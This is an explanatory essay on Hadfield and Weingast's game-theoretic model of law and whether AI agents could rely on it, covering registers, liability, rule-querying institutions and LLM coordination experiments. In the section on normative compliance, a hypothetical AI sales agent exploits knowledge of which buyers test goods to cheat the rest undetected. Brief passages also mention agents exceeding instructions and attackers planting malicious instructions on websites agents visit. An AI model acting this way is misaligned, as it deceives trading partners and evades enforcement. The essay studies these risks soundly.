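For example, suppose a buyer pays $100 a month for an order that is worth $150 if properly filled and nothing if the supplier cheats, and the supplier has a chance to cheat in 20% of months. Without any deterrence, the supplier cheats whenever it can, and the buyer expects a profit of 0.8 × $150 − $100, or $20 a month. The buyer therefore keeps buying, since skipping an order costs it $20. If the supplier never cheated, the buyer would earn $50 a month.

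How much of that extra $30 a buyer gets depends on how closely the public classification matches its own view. Hadfield and Weingast measure the match by *r*, the share of the deliveries a buyer considers wrongful that the institution would also condemn. If *r* is 0.6 for B, deterrence is worth $18 a month to it. Gaining $18 every month forever, starting next month, is worth $162 today, which is more than the $20 cost of a month's boycott.

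Suppose the arrangement is running and the supplier cheats A anyway. If B keeps buying, A will infer that the classification no longer suits B and that B will not help in future. A will then stop boycotting too, since a lone boycott achieves nothing. The supplier can draw the same inference and will go back to cheating both of them. B would have saved $20 but lost protection worth $162. A's inference is reasonable because the buyers' views are private and can shift, so A is never quite sure that the classification still suits B and learns something from whether B boycotts.

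Starting the arrangement is harder. In the 2011 version, A begins by boycotting alone for a month and announcing whose classification it is following. If B joins in the second month, everyone expects joint boycotts from then on. A gives up two months of profit, with a present value of $38, without knowing whether B will follow. With the figures above, if A thinks B is 50% likely to follow, it should start only if the institution would condemn at least 31% of the deliveries that A considers wrongful. B, who joins a boycott already under way, needs the institution to condemn only about 7% of the deliveries that B considers wrongful. A would like to announce a standard close to its own view, but B will not join if the standard ignores B's needs.

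The supplier also has to expect enough buyers to join the boycott. If it thinks each buyer will join with probability *q*, it expects to lose $81 × *q* by cheating. That exceeds the $55 it saves only if *q* is above about 68%.

### Deriving the features of law

Hadfield and Weingast use the term *legal attributes* for features that an institution needs to keep the buyers willing to punish. Legal philosophers such as Lon Fuller had already listed most of them as marks of law or of the rule of law. Philosophers usually justified them on the grounds that people who have to obey the law need clear and settled rules to plan by, or that rulers need to be restrained. Hadfield and Weingast derive them from the needs of the people who enforce the rules.

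Generality follows most directly, because if the institution condemned only wrongs against A, *r* would be zero for B, and B would gain nothing by joining a boycott. The classification therefore has to cover the situations that matter to both buyers. Hadfield and Weingast also expect its rules to be abstract, because the institution cannot know each buyer's circumstances in advance. A retailer without a warehouse could not use a list of past decisions about warehouses to predict how the institution would treat its case.

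Stable rules matter more to the buyers than to the supplier, which only needs to know the rules for this month's delivery. A buyer that joins a boycott loses money now and benefits over many later months. With the figures above, if B expected the rules protecting it to last only one month after the boycott, its gain would be worth $16.20 today, less than the $20 it would give up. B would therefore keep buying, and the threat of a boycott would not deter the supplier.

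B's needs may also change in ways that no rule-maker has foreseen. For example, B may find that it can do without stock if deliveries come on the exact day, while a delivery within ten days may still be good enough under the existing rules. B has more reason to keep supporting the institution if it can present its case and have its new needs taken into account. This is the argument for openness, which Hadfield and Weingast define as public reasoning in which the parties can take part, rather than just the publication of a rulebook.

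Impersonal reasoning means that the same facts lead to the same answer whoever applies the rules. If the answer depended on a particular judge's hunches, the firms would have to ask that judge about every delivery, which would be slow and would reveal private business. If the judge also had a stake in the result, the firms would find the answer even harder to predict. A has such a stake, so it has difficulty offering its own opinion as the standard, even if that opinion happens to agree with B's.

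The classification must also be clear enough for everyone to reach the same answer. Suppose the institution condemns "unreasonable" delay, and B does not join a boycott over chairs that came a week late. A cannot tell whether B has abandoned the arrangement or just considers a week reasonable. The rules can be difficult as long as somebody can settle what they mean, which Hadfield and Weingast suggest is why complex legal systems usually have one final court.

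These derivations differ in strength. The need to cover both buyers follows from the mathematics. The model assumes a stable and unambiguous classification, so it shows that clarity is sufficient for a working boycott but not that it is necessary. Hadfield and Weingast expect the arrangement to survive some ambiguity, though perhaps not much. Their arguments for impersonal reasoning and open procedure are interpretations of the model or conjectures about a richer one.

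### Stability without justice

The derivation does not require the rules to be good. It only requires the institution to keep the support of those whose help it needs, which may take much less than equal treatment. In the worked example, B would join a boycott even if the institution condemned only one in ten of the wrongs that B suffers while condemning nine in ten of A's. This arrangement would be fragile, because a small change in B's needs could push the match below the roughly 7% that B requires. Hadfield and Weingast also expect rules that treat the two buyers alike to have a better chance of taking hold.

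Law may not protect people whose help isn't needed to enforce it. Hadfield and Weingast imagine adding a third buyer, C, when a boycott by two buyers is still enough to deter the seller. If A and B belong to an elite and C is a peasant, A and B can maintain an order in which cheating C is not an offence. C gains protection if the seller sometimes deals only with C and one other buyer, because C must then join the boycott for it to deter the seller.

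They also mention that the seller could be a landlord and the buyers serfs, who might unite against a landlord who took more than the customary share of the harvest. A classification that protected serfs in this way could be general, stable, open and impersonal and still treat serfdom itself as proper.

The model gives even less weight to the interests of the party being punished. Nobody boycotts a seller over a delivery that satisfied the buyer, because the buyer does not report it. Hadfield and Weingast acknowledge that this leaves out buyers who might threaten to invoke the rules against a satisfactory delivery to extract money. So the model cannot show that its legal order protects sellers from false accusations.

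### Objections to the model

Truth on the Market's *What is Law?* describes the model as an existence proof. The model shows that legal order without central enforcement is possible under certain assumptions, but does not predict when it will appear. Hadfield and Weingast point to real cases where such an order apparently existed, including medieval Iceland and California during the Gold Rush. These cases make the theory more plausible but do not test the signalling mechanism, since people there may have punished wrongdoers out of anger or loyalty.

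The most serious limitation is that the boycott needs both buyers. In a market with a hundred buyers, a boycott by sixty might be enough, and each of the hundred would prefer to be among the other forty. Hadfield and Weingast accept that such free riding could destroy the arrangement. They reply that a free rider still loses something, because its absence makes others doubt that the institution has enough support. They expect this to work when only a few traders can punish any particular wrong, so that each absence is noticeable. An evolutionary model by Boyd, Gintis and Bowles gives them some support. In it, potential punishers first signal that they are willing to punish, and groups tend to end up with just enough punishers to make punishment worthwhile.

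This reply is convincing for a small guild whose members know one another, but much weaker for a large marketplace, where one buyer's decision to keep ordering would hardly change anyone's beliefs.

The need for a second boycotter also depends partly on the assumption that a boycott lasts one month. In the worked example, a lone buyer who stayed away for two months would cost the supplier about $77, more than the $55 it saves by cheating. But the buyer would give up two months' profit to protect only itself, and the supplier would still have to guess which deliveries that buyer considers wrongful. Near the top of the cost range, even two months would not be enough to deter cheating. A public classification would therefore still be useful if longer boycotts were possible, though the case for collective punishment would be less clear.

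Hadfield and Weingast do not explain where the institution comes from or why traders choose one over another. They suggest that where several compete, as in medieval Europe, those with clear and neutral procedures will attract more support. But traders might also settle on whichever institution the strongest buyer announces first. In their 2014 review, Hadfield and Weingast describe the rule of law as an equilibrium that institutions, beliefs and behaviour produce together, and admit that they cannot yet say how to build it where it does not exist. This is a large omission for a market of AI agents, which has no settled institutions of its own.

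The blog post *The rule of law and game theory* (2014) objects that much of law has little to do with coordination. Drivers keep to the same side of the road with almost no help from the police, but they slow down because of speed cameras and points on their licences. The post calls it bizarre to assume that only enforcement by ordinary people can make a legal order stable.

The speeding example counts against any claim that all law works like a boycott, but it is a weaker objection to the model itself. Hadfield and Weingast leave out the police to find out whether order is possible without them, and they suggest that free riding may be a key reason states took over enforcement. They also suspect, more boldly, that every legal order relies to some extent on people's willingness to help. The economist Kaushik Basu gives this some support by pointing out that police and judges must themselves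 choose to follow the law. But the model does not show how much of a modern state's law depends on such choices.

### Whether the model fits AI agents

Hadfield and later co-authors have applied the model to AI agents because it assumes nothing specifically human. The buyers pursue their own returns and draw inferences from what others do, with no taste for fairness or anger at cheats. In principle, software that did the same could replace the buyers or the seller.

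The buyers and the seller also have properties that an AI agent may lack. They stay in the market forever, everyone recognises them from month to month, and a boycott costs them money.

A sales agent that will be shut down after a single deal has no future orders to lose. In the worked example, even a joint boycott does not deter a supplier that values a dollar next month at less than about 61 cents today. The firm that owns the agent usually plans further ahead, so the threat of a boycott can still work if the agent gives proper weight to the firm's future profits. An agent instructed only to maximise this month's margin will cheat, and its owner will lose the customers.

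The same applies to buyers. A retailer's purchasing agent that places orders every month can gain from keeping a supplier honest, but a shopping agent that someone uses once to buy a sofa has almost no reason to avoid a shop that cheated a stranger. An owner who asked for the lowest price may even be annoyed if the agent avoids that shop.

Identity is a bigger problem for software agents than for most firms, because an agent can easily be copied or renamed. If a supplier's agent can cheat under one name and return under another, the buyers will boycott a name that nobody uses any more. With the figures above, cheating becomes profitable once the supplier has more than about a 32% chance of escaping recognition. Buyers need lasting identities too, because if A cannot tell which agents joined the last boycott, it learns nothing about whether B still supports the arrangement. Registering agents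 and tying them to their owners might fix this, though someone would have to run the register.

An AI agent normally owns no money, and a boycott harms it only if its designers make it count lost business as a cost. The agent can resemble the seller in the model only when it and its owner are considered together. How well the model fits therefore depends on how owners and developers write the agent's objectives, which will have gaps.

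It is also uncertain how closely current agents resemble maximisers. In Anthropic's trial market, instructions to bargain aggressively made no clear difference. That is only one small trial, but it is a reason not to assume that an agent will single-mindedly pursue whatever its owner wants.

AI agents might suit the model better than people do in some ways. They could check a public classification before every order and record each boycott without relying on gossip. Agents built on the same system might also interpret rules similarly. Hadfield and Weingast say that traders who already agreed on every case of cheating would not need an outside institution. But agents with identical reasoning would still serve retailers with different needs, so a three-day delay could be harmless to one retailer and ruinous to another.

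Easy consultation could also let an agent search every satisfactory delivery for a technical breach and demand a discount for keeping quiet. The model leaves out this kind of opportunism.

Developers might try to avoid the problem of motivation by building agents that boycott anyone the official institution condemns. That would end free riding among those agents, but it could weaken the institution's reason to keep its legal attributes. In Jotwell, which reviews legal scholarship, Lisa Austin describes a 2016 follow-up paper in which Hadfield and Weingast argue that governments that both make and enforce the law do not reliably produce the rule of law. They argue that an institution has a reliable incentive to stay general, open and impersonal only if it needs private individuals to help with enforcement. Austin suggests that this incentive may already be weakening, because police can get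 information from telecommunications companies instead of waiting for witnesses to come forward.

Agents that boycotted on command would further weaken the institution's incentive to serve B. In the model, B stops helping to punish wrongdoers once the classification no longer serves it well enough, so the institution has to consider B's interests. If B's purchasing agent keeps punishing whomever the institution names, the institution can ignore those interests and keep its power.

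## What AI agents would need in order to rely on law

To rely on law as the traders in Hadfield and Weingast's boycott model do, an AI agent would need an identity that can be traced to someone answerable, a way to find out whether an act is allowed before doing it, and the ability and disposition to use the answer. Most of the institutions that might meet these needs are still proposals. The law already settles a more basic point, that two agents can make a binding contract.

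### Contracts that nobody reads

The National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws' *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999) is a model statute for US states to adopt. It binds users to the acts of their "electronic agents", meaning programs that start or respond to dealings without a person reviewing each step. Minnesota's version of the central rule, Minnesota Statutes' *325L.14 Automated Transactions*, allows two firms' electronic agents to form a contract even if no individual knew what the agents were doing or reviewed the terms.

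The drafters' comments treat an electronic agent as a tool with no will of its own, so its user is responsible for the results. The drafters had in mind a carmaker's computer that orders parts from a supplier's computer within limits that people have programmed. But they also foresaw that artificial intelligence might produce agents that act "autonomously, and not just automatically", and left the courts to adapt the definition.

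The Act deliberately leaves the rest of contract law unchanged. Ordinary law still determines the terms of an automated contract, including any trade customs that law takes into account. In the chairs example, the Act would establish that the retailer and the supplier have a contract, but who bears the $30,000 loss would still depend on the default rule.

The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law adopted its Model Law on Automated Contracting in July 2024 (UNCITRAL, 2025). A model law binds nobody until a state enacts it. This one expressly covers systems that can respond differently to the same input, as AI agents often do.

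Suppose the purchasing agent orders 100,000 chairs instead of 10,000. Unless the parties have agreed on another procedure, the order counts as the retailer's because the retailer uses the agent, and the retailer cannot disown it merely because nobody expected it. Under an optional article, however, the supplier cannot rely on the order if the retailer could not reasonably have expected it and the supplier knew, or should have known, that the retailer did not expect it. A sales manager who remembers that the retailer has never bought more than 12,000 chairs should know that the order is unexpected. It is less clear what a supplier "knows" when only its sales agent has seen the order. UNCITRAL's working group discussed principles on state of mind in 2023, but the final text has no separate article on the subject.

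When the commission was preparing the model law, firms mostly used automated contracting for routine purchases or on platforms whose rules the parties had already accepted. The commission expected that agents would eventually make deals without any such framework. In those deals, a rule that assigns an agent's acts to its user does little to help a trader that cannot find the user.

### Whom to sue

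Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, points out that the agents of mid-2025 hardly raised this problem. OpenAI's Operator, for example, could not buy groceries until the user entered a name and card details. But developers want agents that work for days without interruption. After weeks of dealing with such an agent, a supplier might discover only when a payment fails that it does not know where to send legal papers.

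Company law uses registers so that anyone with a claim against a company can look up an address and a named representative who accepts legal documents, without tracing the shareholders. Hadfield proposes that governments create similar registers for AI agents, so that each agent has a public, lasting and traceable identity. This would also make it harder for an agent that cheated to escape a boycott by returning under a new name.

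She suggests that one way to enforce registration is to require an agent's trading partners to check that it is registered. Employers already face penalties if they fail to check that a new employee may work in the country. If traders had a similar duty, a registrar could shut an agent out of the market by revoking its registration, because the law would in effect require traders to boycott it. A trader who left the boycott to others would risk a penalty.

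Such an off-switch gives the registrar a lot of power. If an official revokes the wrong registration, the supplier's agent cannot sell a chair until someone corrects the mistake. A government could also threaten to revoke the registrations of firms it dislikes. The history of registers gives some reason to worry. Hadfield and Koh note that the Qin dynasty imposed surnames on its population as early as the fourth century BCE to make taxation, forced labour and conscription easier.

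*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) describes the technical side of identification. *Identity binding* ties an agent's actions to a person or company. Each running copy of an agent would also have its own ID, because two copies of the same software may serve different firms and behave differently. The ID can hold certificates, or checkable claims about the agent, such as which tools it can use or how much it may do without human approval. When an agent splits a job among sub-agents, IDs would also help link each sub-agent to the agent that created it. The login tokens that websites use today cannot do this, and they work for only one service at a time.

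An agent can be linked to its owner without making the owner's identity public. Chan and colleagues suggest that a trusted intermediary could hold the owner's details and release them when someone needs them for legal action, as internet providers do in criminal investigations. This is more private than the public record that Hadfield proposes. A register might combine the two ideas by listing only a representative who accepts legal papers and keeping the owner's name confidential until a court asks for it.

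Even so, someone has to collect the information, and it can leak. Chan and colleagues warn that a loss of anonymity could endanger people and discourage whistleblowers. Attackers could also use logs of agents' activity to choose which agents to hijack, then plant malicious instructions on the websites those agents often visit. An online shop that serves both AI agents and ordinary programs would also find it hard to require IDs, because ordinary programs have none and the shop cannot easily demand them from agents alone.

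By late 2026, technical standards met some of these needs. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) describes the Model Context Protocol, which connects agents to tools and data, and the Agent2Agent Protocol, through which agents communicate. It also lists systems that authenticate software, including OAuth 2.1, SPIFFE and Microsoft's Entra Agent ID. A supplier can use these systems to confirm that an agent exists and has technical permission to act, but not to establish who is legally responsible for the agent or whether the person who gave it authority had the right to do so. Blycha and colleagues are promoting their own registry design, so they have an interest in finding this gap, but one would expect it in tools that engineers built for communication and access control.

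The law had developed less, at least in the countries Hadfield mentions. China had registers for algorithms and chatbots, but the United States had none specifically for AI when she wrote.

### Who pays

A register of agents has to show whom a trader can hold liable. One of the two options Hadfield and Koh set out is to register each agent to a person or company that is responsible for everything the agent does. In a 2024 case that Blycha and colleagues cite, a tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements.

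Hadfield and Koh think it would be difficult to hold owners liable for everything their AI agents do. The law seldom holds people liable for what they could neither foresee nor prevent, and even strict liability for defective products has exceptions. Someone who employs a human agent is liable only for acts within the agent's actual or apparent authority. An instruction as broad as "go make $1 million" sets few limits on an AI agent, and it is unclear whether owners will be able to impose limits reliably.

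Blycha and colleagues think foreseeability is a smaller obstacle. They read the case law as requiring only that a person could foresee the kind of harm, not the exact way it came about. Agents have already exceeded their instructions in published incidents, so a firm that deploys one can foresee that its own might do the same. Blycha and colleagues worry more about the size of a firm's potential liability. If firms cannot manage or insure the risk, strict liability may stop them from using agents at all.

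The other option is to make the agent a legal person, as the law does with a company. It could then own property, make contracts in its own name, and sue and be sued. Hadfield thinks there is a reasonable chance the law will develop this way if agents become as independent as their developers hope. Tracing every transaction to particular people is expensive, and it can be hard to justify holding one person responsible for another's unforeseeable acts. The agent would need assets or insurance that a court could use to pay its debts.

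How well this protects other traders depends on how much the agent owns. If the supplier's agent owes the retailer $30,000 and has $5,000 in its account and no insurance, the retailer loses $25,000, even if the supplier has collected large profits from the agent's earlier sales. Owners would have good reason to keep little money in such accounts. Lawmakers could require a minimum balance or insurance, though a high minimum would shut out small firms. Registering the agent to a solvent owner avoids this problem. It also fits the boycott model better, because a firm with future business to lose has a reason to control its agent.

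Under either option, someone must decide how much of an agent's past to record. Hadfield and Koh ask whether one breach, perhaps accidental, should bar an agent forever. Lasting records discourage bad behaviour, but they can also drive too much business to a few agents with long, clean histories. Agents might also erase or falsify their records. In a model by Pei that Hadfield and Koh cite, players can manipulate their records, and cooperation always breaks down if the players are long-lived, though it sometimes survives if they are "medium-lived". So a lasting identity is not enough to sustain cooperation unless its record is hard to forge.

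### Asking before acting

Besides knowing whom to sue, an agent needs to know what it may do. People find this out by consulting a lawyer, asking colleagues or following news of court decisions. In *Building AI for the Democratic Matrix*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Trivedi, Hadfield and Hadfield-Menell look for equivalents that AI agents could use, starting with classification institutions that already exist online.

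A *certificate authority* vouches for the identity of websites and can withdraw its certificate from one that breaches security standards. The three co-authors suggest that similar bodies could certify that an agent respects legal requirements, and that two agents could check each other's certificates before they deal. These bodies would need new methods, because today's certificate authorities are not equipped to examine how an AI system behaves. They would also need a way to confirm that the agent running is the one they certified.

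Certifiers can also be incompetent, or serve the firms they certify. Chan and colleagues give the example of TrustARC, which often certified websites' privacy policies without any checks. Edelman found that sites with its certificate were significantly less trustworthy than sites without one, so an agent that relied on the certificate would have done better to ignore it. Certified sites were probably worse because the least trustworthy sites had the most to gain from a certificate.

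*Reputation networks* collect ratings of past dealings, as online marketplaces do, so traders can avoid anyone with a poor rating. They help predict how a particular agent will behave, but are less useful for classifying an act that nobody has tried before.

One existing system gives immediate answers about legality. Platforms compare images with registries of digital fingerprints of known child sexual abuse material and block any that match. The check is fast because an image either matches or does not, but this method cannot determine whether a week's delay is "reasonable".

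For questions that need judgment, the Knight First Amendment Institute essay proposes *Model Specification Institutions*. Such an institution would convene citizens' assemblies, expert panels or juries to write and maintain a document on how agents should behave. It would publish examples and scoring models that developers could use in training, and it would answer agents' queries during a task. A government could run one, as could a trade association for voluntary members. Democratic procedures, not AI developers, would determine who sits on the panels, much as the law determines how courts select juries.

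### An unpaid judgment

One of the essay's cases shows how a query might work. A large retailer's AI agent chooses among perhaps thousands of suppliers on price, quality and reliability. A supplier has won a small-claims judgment against the retailer for unpaid bills and wants the money before it delivers the current order. In one version, the supplier cannot do without the retailer's business, and in another the retailer cannot do without the supplier.

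An agent that considered only bargaining power would pay the supplier the retailer needed and delay paying the one that needed the retailer. If the agent could query a Model Specification Institution, it would first ask a state-run service whether the judgment exists and is valid. Suppose the service confirms a valid judgment for $6,000. It may still be unclear how soon the retailer must pay and whether anything excuses a refusal.

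The agent would then consult the institution's document, where a general sentence about honouring court orders might be enough. But the retailer might say it has since found faults in some of the goods and wants to deduct their cost. The agent could refer this question to a human jury, or to a model that predicts a jury's decision and that the institution regularly checks against real cases.

If the answer is that withholding payment is unacceptable, the agent can then estimate the consequences of refusing to pay, including the chance that other suppliers will hear of it and demand payment in advance. If the agent has the authority, it can pay. Otherwise, it can tell the retailer's managers the likely consequences of refusing.

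The supplier's agent can ask the same question and get the same answer, which matters more for coordination than how good the answer is. A private legal adviser might give the retailer's agent equally good advice, but the supplier's agent would not know about it and might still expect a refusal. With a public service, each agent knows that the other can look up the answer, so even the weaker supplier has some reason to insist on payment.

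This benefit disappears if the two agents consult different institutions. A retailers' association has an interest in treating late payment leniently, while a suppliers' association would rather treat it strictly. If each agent follows its own side's institution, both may refuse to give way, each with an official answer in its favour. The three co-authors accept that a shared classification must be unique, and that some higher institution has to decide which body governs which questions. Keeping developers from choosing the panels guards against capture by developers, but an industry can still lobby whoever does choose them.

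The institution would also build up a record of doubtful acts that firms had considered. The retailer's query shows that it may be thinking of ignoring a court order. If prosecutors or competitors could read such queries, owners might tell their agents to stop asking.

Slow courts and vague rules are harder to deal with. Blycha and colleagues complain that courts rule on agents' conduct slowly and after the event, if at all. They propose attaching machine-readable legal instruments to each registered agent, so that software can test every act against the law in force at that moment. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay is more sceptical of writing rules into software beforehand, because general rules leave gaps and nobody can always know in advance how the responsible institution will fill them.

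A jury can fill a gap, but if twelve jurors each earn $20 an hour and spend half an hour on a case, their answer costs $120. That may be worth paying in a dispute over $6,000, but not in one over a $12 lamp. Most answers would therefore have to come from the predictive model, and a court might later disagree with it. The two agents would still have coordinated, because both acted on the same answer. But a firm that followed an official prediction could still have broken the law, unless the law protected firms that relied on such predictions in good faith.

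### Predicting rules and keeping them

An answer is useful only to an agent that can apply it and is disposed to do so. Trivedi, Hadfield and Hadfield-Menell call the ability *normative competence* and the disposition *normative compliance*, and define both mathematically in the Knight First Amendment Institute essay.

The model starts with a game in which agents act repeatedly. A function *C* labels each act in each situation as permissible or impermissible, and a sanctioning scheme *σ* specifies how the agents respond to violations. The strategies *π\** form an equilibrium in which the agents apply those sanctions. Together, *C*, *σ* and *π\** make up the normative environment, *θ*. An agent entering an unfamiliar trade does not know *θ*, so it assigns probabilities to the possible environments and revises them as it receives feedback, such as complaints or a fall in orders.

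An agent is *ε-normatively competent* if its value across the possible environments is within *ε* of what an agent that already knew *θ* would achieve. Value accounts for material payoffs and expected sanctions, and a smaller *ε* means greater competence. For example, if an informed sales agent would earn $100,000 in a season after sanctions and a newcomer earns $97,000, the newcomer falls short by $3,000.

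Some of that shortfall may be unavoidable. If the only way to learn a rule is to break it and suffer the penalty, even the best newcomer will sometimes do so. An institution that answers questions about the rules would help newcomers avoid some of these penalties. The co-authors also hypothesize that human rule systems have enough in common for an agent to apply lessons from one to another.

They measure compliance by *sanction regret*, the number of sanctionable acts an agent commits beyond those in the equilibrium *π\**, with later acts counting for less. An agent with low sanction regret keeps to the rules even when nobody is likely to punish a breach. They compare this with Adam Smith's "impartial spectator", an imagined observer whose judgment leads a moral person to avoid deserving blame, even if nobody would blame them.

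An agent can be highly competent without being compliant. Suppose each supplier in a trade has 20 orders for oak tables and could save $5,000 per order by using cheaper wood. Five of the buyers test the wood and would discover a swap 80% of the time, and each discovery would cost the supplier $40,000 in damages and lost business. The other fifteen never test. Human sales staff cannot tell which buyers test, so they face an average discovery risk of 20% per swap. The expected penalty is $8,000, more than the $5,000 saving, so the suppliers all use oak.

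An AI agent that searches buyers' reviews and complaints might work out which of them test the wood. It could then send oak to those five and cheaper wood to the other fifteen, and gain $75,000. It would be more competent than an agent that supplied oak to everyone, because it would earn more after sanctions. But it would also commit fifteen more sanctionable acts than that agent, which would commit none.

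Supplying oak to everyone was an equilibrium only when suppliers could not tell which buyers test. The AI agent now can, which upsets the equilibrium. Similarly, the co-authors treat compliance separately because AI systems may behave in unexpected ways that defeat existing methods of enforcement.

They also want agents to help enforce the law by refusing to deal with those who break it. Otherwise, sellers would have less to fear from breaking the law as AI agents replace human buyers.

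Sanction regret is hard to measure outside a laboratory. A researcher who designs a simulated market can count every breach, but a real buyer learns only about the breaches that someone discovers. The agent that swaps the wood may therefore have a record that looks as clean as an honest agent's.

Not every owner will want a compliant agent. Under UNCITRAL's model law, a firm cannot normally escape the consequences of breaking a rule by blaming its automated system. This deters the firm only if someone is likely to discover the breach. Otherwise, the firm does better with an agent that is competent but not compliant, because it pays for the breaches that others discover and keeps the profit from the rest.

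Regulators might therefore have to demand compliance themselves. Hadfield suggests that registrars could refuse to register agents without suitable training and remove those that break the law. Hadfield and Koh consider licensing agents that work in fields such as law or finance, as human professionals are licensed. The licensing body would have to judge in advance how an agent will behave when it expects nobody to notice. Chan and colleagues doubt that testers can yet say much about whether an agent will ever violate a safety constraint, and warn that certificates could create a false sense of security.

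## Do AI agents coordinate on shared rules? The experiments

Registers and certificates are worth building only if AI agents respond to public rules, and researchers have just begun to test whether they do. In most of the experiments, *large language models*, the text-generating systems behind most current AI agents, play games like those McAdams and Nadler gave to students. None of the experiments involves real law, but they test abilities that the focal point theory assumes, such as predicting another party's choice and acting on the prediction.

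### Taking turns

In *Battle of the Sexes*, two players want to make the same choice, but each prefers a different one. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) uses a version in which one player gets 10 points and the other 7 if both choose A, the reverse if both choose B, and nothing if they choose differently. If both players give way, they choose differently and get nothing, whereas in Hawk/Dove two accommodating players split the loss.

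If the players randomise as the mixed equilibrium requires, each picks its own favourite about 59% of the time, so they match in only 48% of rounds and average 4.1 points. If they take turns, they match every time and average 8.5.

*Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (2023) had OpenAI's GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 play repeated games with one another and with programmed strategies that imitate people. The models did well in games that reward self-interest, such as the repeated prisoner's dilemma, but worse in Battle of the Sexes, a coordination game. A survey, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), notes that GPT-4 could predict that its partner would keep alternating when asked, but did not act on this prediction. It coordinated better, including with human partners, when researchers prompted it to think about the other player's move before choosing its own.

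In the chair dispute, an agent with GPT-4's weakness could recite the seller-pays rule, predict that the buyer will insist, and still refuse the reduction.

Later models varied widely in how well they coordinated. In the first round of a repeated Battle of the Sexes in *FAIRGAME* (2025), Mistral Large, Llama 3.1 405B and GPT-4o tended to choose opposite options, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet matched more often. All four improved with practice. By the end, Claude coordinated almost perfectly and GPT-4o moderately well, but Llama still mostly failed to match. These models are all out of date, so their ranking matters less than the need for practice, which two firms' agents will not get if they meet only over a single late delivery.

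*Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) describes the harder problem of coordination between agents that have no shared history and cannot communicate. Its benchmark is the mixed equilibrium. Players can do better in a *correlated equilibrium*, where each follows a signal and neither gains by ignoring it. A public default rule is a signal of this kind. If agents beat the benchmark without a signal, something else must be coordinating them. Copies of one model may coordinate because they reason identically, but a retailer and a supplier that use different developers' models cannot rely on that.

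### Conventions without a lawmaker

Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, tested whether a group of models would agree on a convention with no one in charge. They repeatedly paired agents at random from a population of 24. Each agent chose one of ten letters, and both gained points if they matched and lost points if they did not. An agent could see its last five encounters, but its prompt did not mention a wider population.

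With three of the four models, the whole population had settled on one letter by about the fifteenth round. Llama 2, the oldest model, took longer. Populations of up to 200 agents also reached agreement. So AI agents do not always need a lawmaker to coordinate, at least when they meet often and have no preference between the conventions. The dispute over the chairs is harder because every seller would prefer the convention that buyers pay.

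Agents settled on some letters more often than others, even in tests where they showed no detectable preference at their first encounter. The bias developed as they gained experience. In one two-letter test, agents that matched kept their letter 99.4% of the time, and agents that failed to match switched 97.3% of the time. By the third encounter, however, they treated the two letters differently after equivalent histories. If trade customs among AI agents arose in the same way, they might reflect quirks of the underlying models that no trader or legislator chose.

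Ashery and her co-authors also added agents that always used a rival letter. Once there were enough of them, the whole population switched, and it took more of them to displace a letter that the model favoured. This suggests that a law could replace an established custom if enough registered agents always followed the law, because the others might then find it best to follow it too. But a large retailer with thousands of agents could use the same method to impose its own terms. Displacing a custom might also be harder than in the experiment, where an agent lost nothing by switching letters once its partners had switched.

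Newer models also form conventions, as ten of twelve did in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026). The same models behaved much less like people in the prisoner's dilemma. People typically cooperate in 20% to 50% of rounds, while every model cooperated either far more often or not at all. Human experiments may therefore be a better guide to how AI agents choose among equilibria than to how they respond to the temptation to cheat.

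Results from open networks are less encouraging. *Governance by Design* (Ruan, 2026) cites a study by Yee and Sharma of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents with more than 770,000 registered, about 12% of them active. The study found signs of norms and specialised roles, but attempts at cooperative tasks succeeded only 6.7% of the time. Those tasks were presumably much harder than matching a letter, so the figure does not contradict Ashery and her co-authors, but it is a reason not to assume that agents able to agree on a letter can also organise a boycott.

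### What stands out to a model

Strangers with no shared history have to rely on what seems obvious, as Schelling's respondents did when they chose Grand Central Station. In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) tested more than 20 models on 28 multiple-choice questions that earlier researchers had put to people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. They estimated how likely two randomly chosen respondents were to give the same answer.

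When told just to pick an answer, models matched one another more often than people did. Their advantage shrank when both were told to coordinate. Models remained competitive on the Amsterdam questions, but people did clearly better on the Nottingham ones. People used cultural associations, while models relied more on structural features, such as which option was in the middle.

More reasoning did not help. GPT-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, often wrote a long justification and then chose the first option, even though the list was shuffled. Two agents that do this will choose differently whenever they see the options in different orders. The models did better when Aharon and colleagues asked for the option most culturally relevant to humans, matching one another at least as often as people did.

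These results give some support to the case for published rules. If people and models find different things obvious, a buyer's human manager and a seller's AI agent may expect different settlements, and a rule that both can look up could replace their guesses. But the study did not include a rule, so it cannot show that models would give a rule more weight than the order of a list.

Aharon and colleagues also used a game with partly opposed interests, the Bargaining Table. Each of two players privately assigns every disc on a board to itself or to the other player. If they agree about a disc, the player they both named gets its value. If they disagree, each loses a fifth of the disc's value. The researchers matched the models' choices with those that university students had made in an earlier study.

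GPT-oss-120B contested few discs and behaved much like a simple program that gives each disc to the nearer player. It averaged 28.5 points, and the students averaged 32.0. The smaller GPT-oss-20B also averaged 28.5, but the students it faced averaged only 18.8. When prompted to be greedy, the smaller model averaged 25.3 and the students 15.0. This drop for both sides is a small-scale version of the race to the bottom that Hadfield and Koh fear when owners choose their agents' preferences.

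Of these experiments, the Bargaining Table is most like the late delivery, because both sides want the disc and both lose if they clash. But the focal point in the game is each disc's position on the board, and a port closure is not obviously nearer to one firm than to the other.

### A useless rule that helped

The traders in Hadfield and Weingast's model also have to punish wrongs done to others. In *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (2020), Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues studied how agents might learn to do this. They used *reinforcement learning*, in which software starts with no skills and gradually adjusts its behaviour to earn more reward. The agents did not use language and had no concept of a rule.

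The agents moved around a grid eating berries worth 4 points each. One colour of berry was poisonous, but the poison took effect only after 100 time steps, when it cut the value of every later berry to 1 point. This delay made it very hard for an agent to discover which colour was poisonous. Agents could also fire a "punishing beam" at each other. The agent that fired lost 20 points, and its target lost 35.

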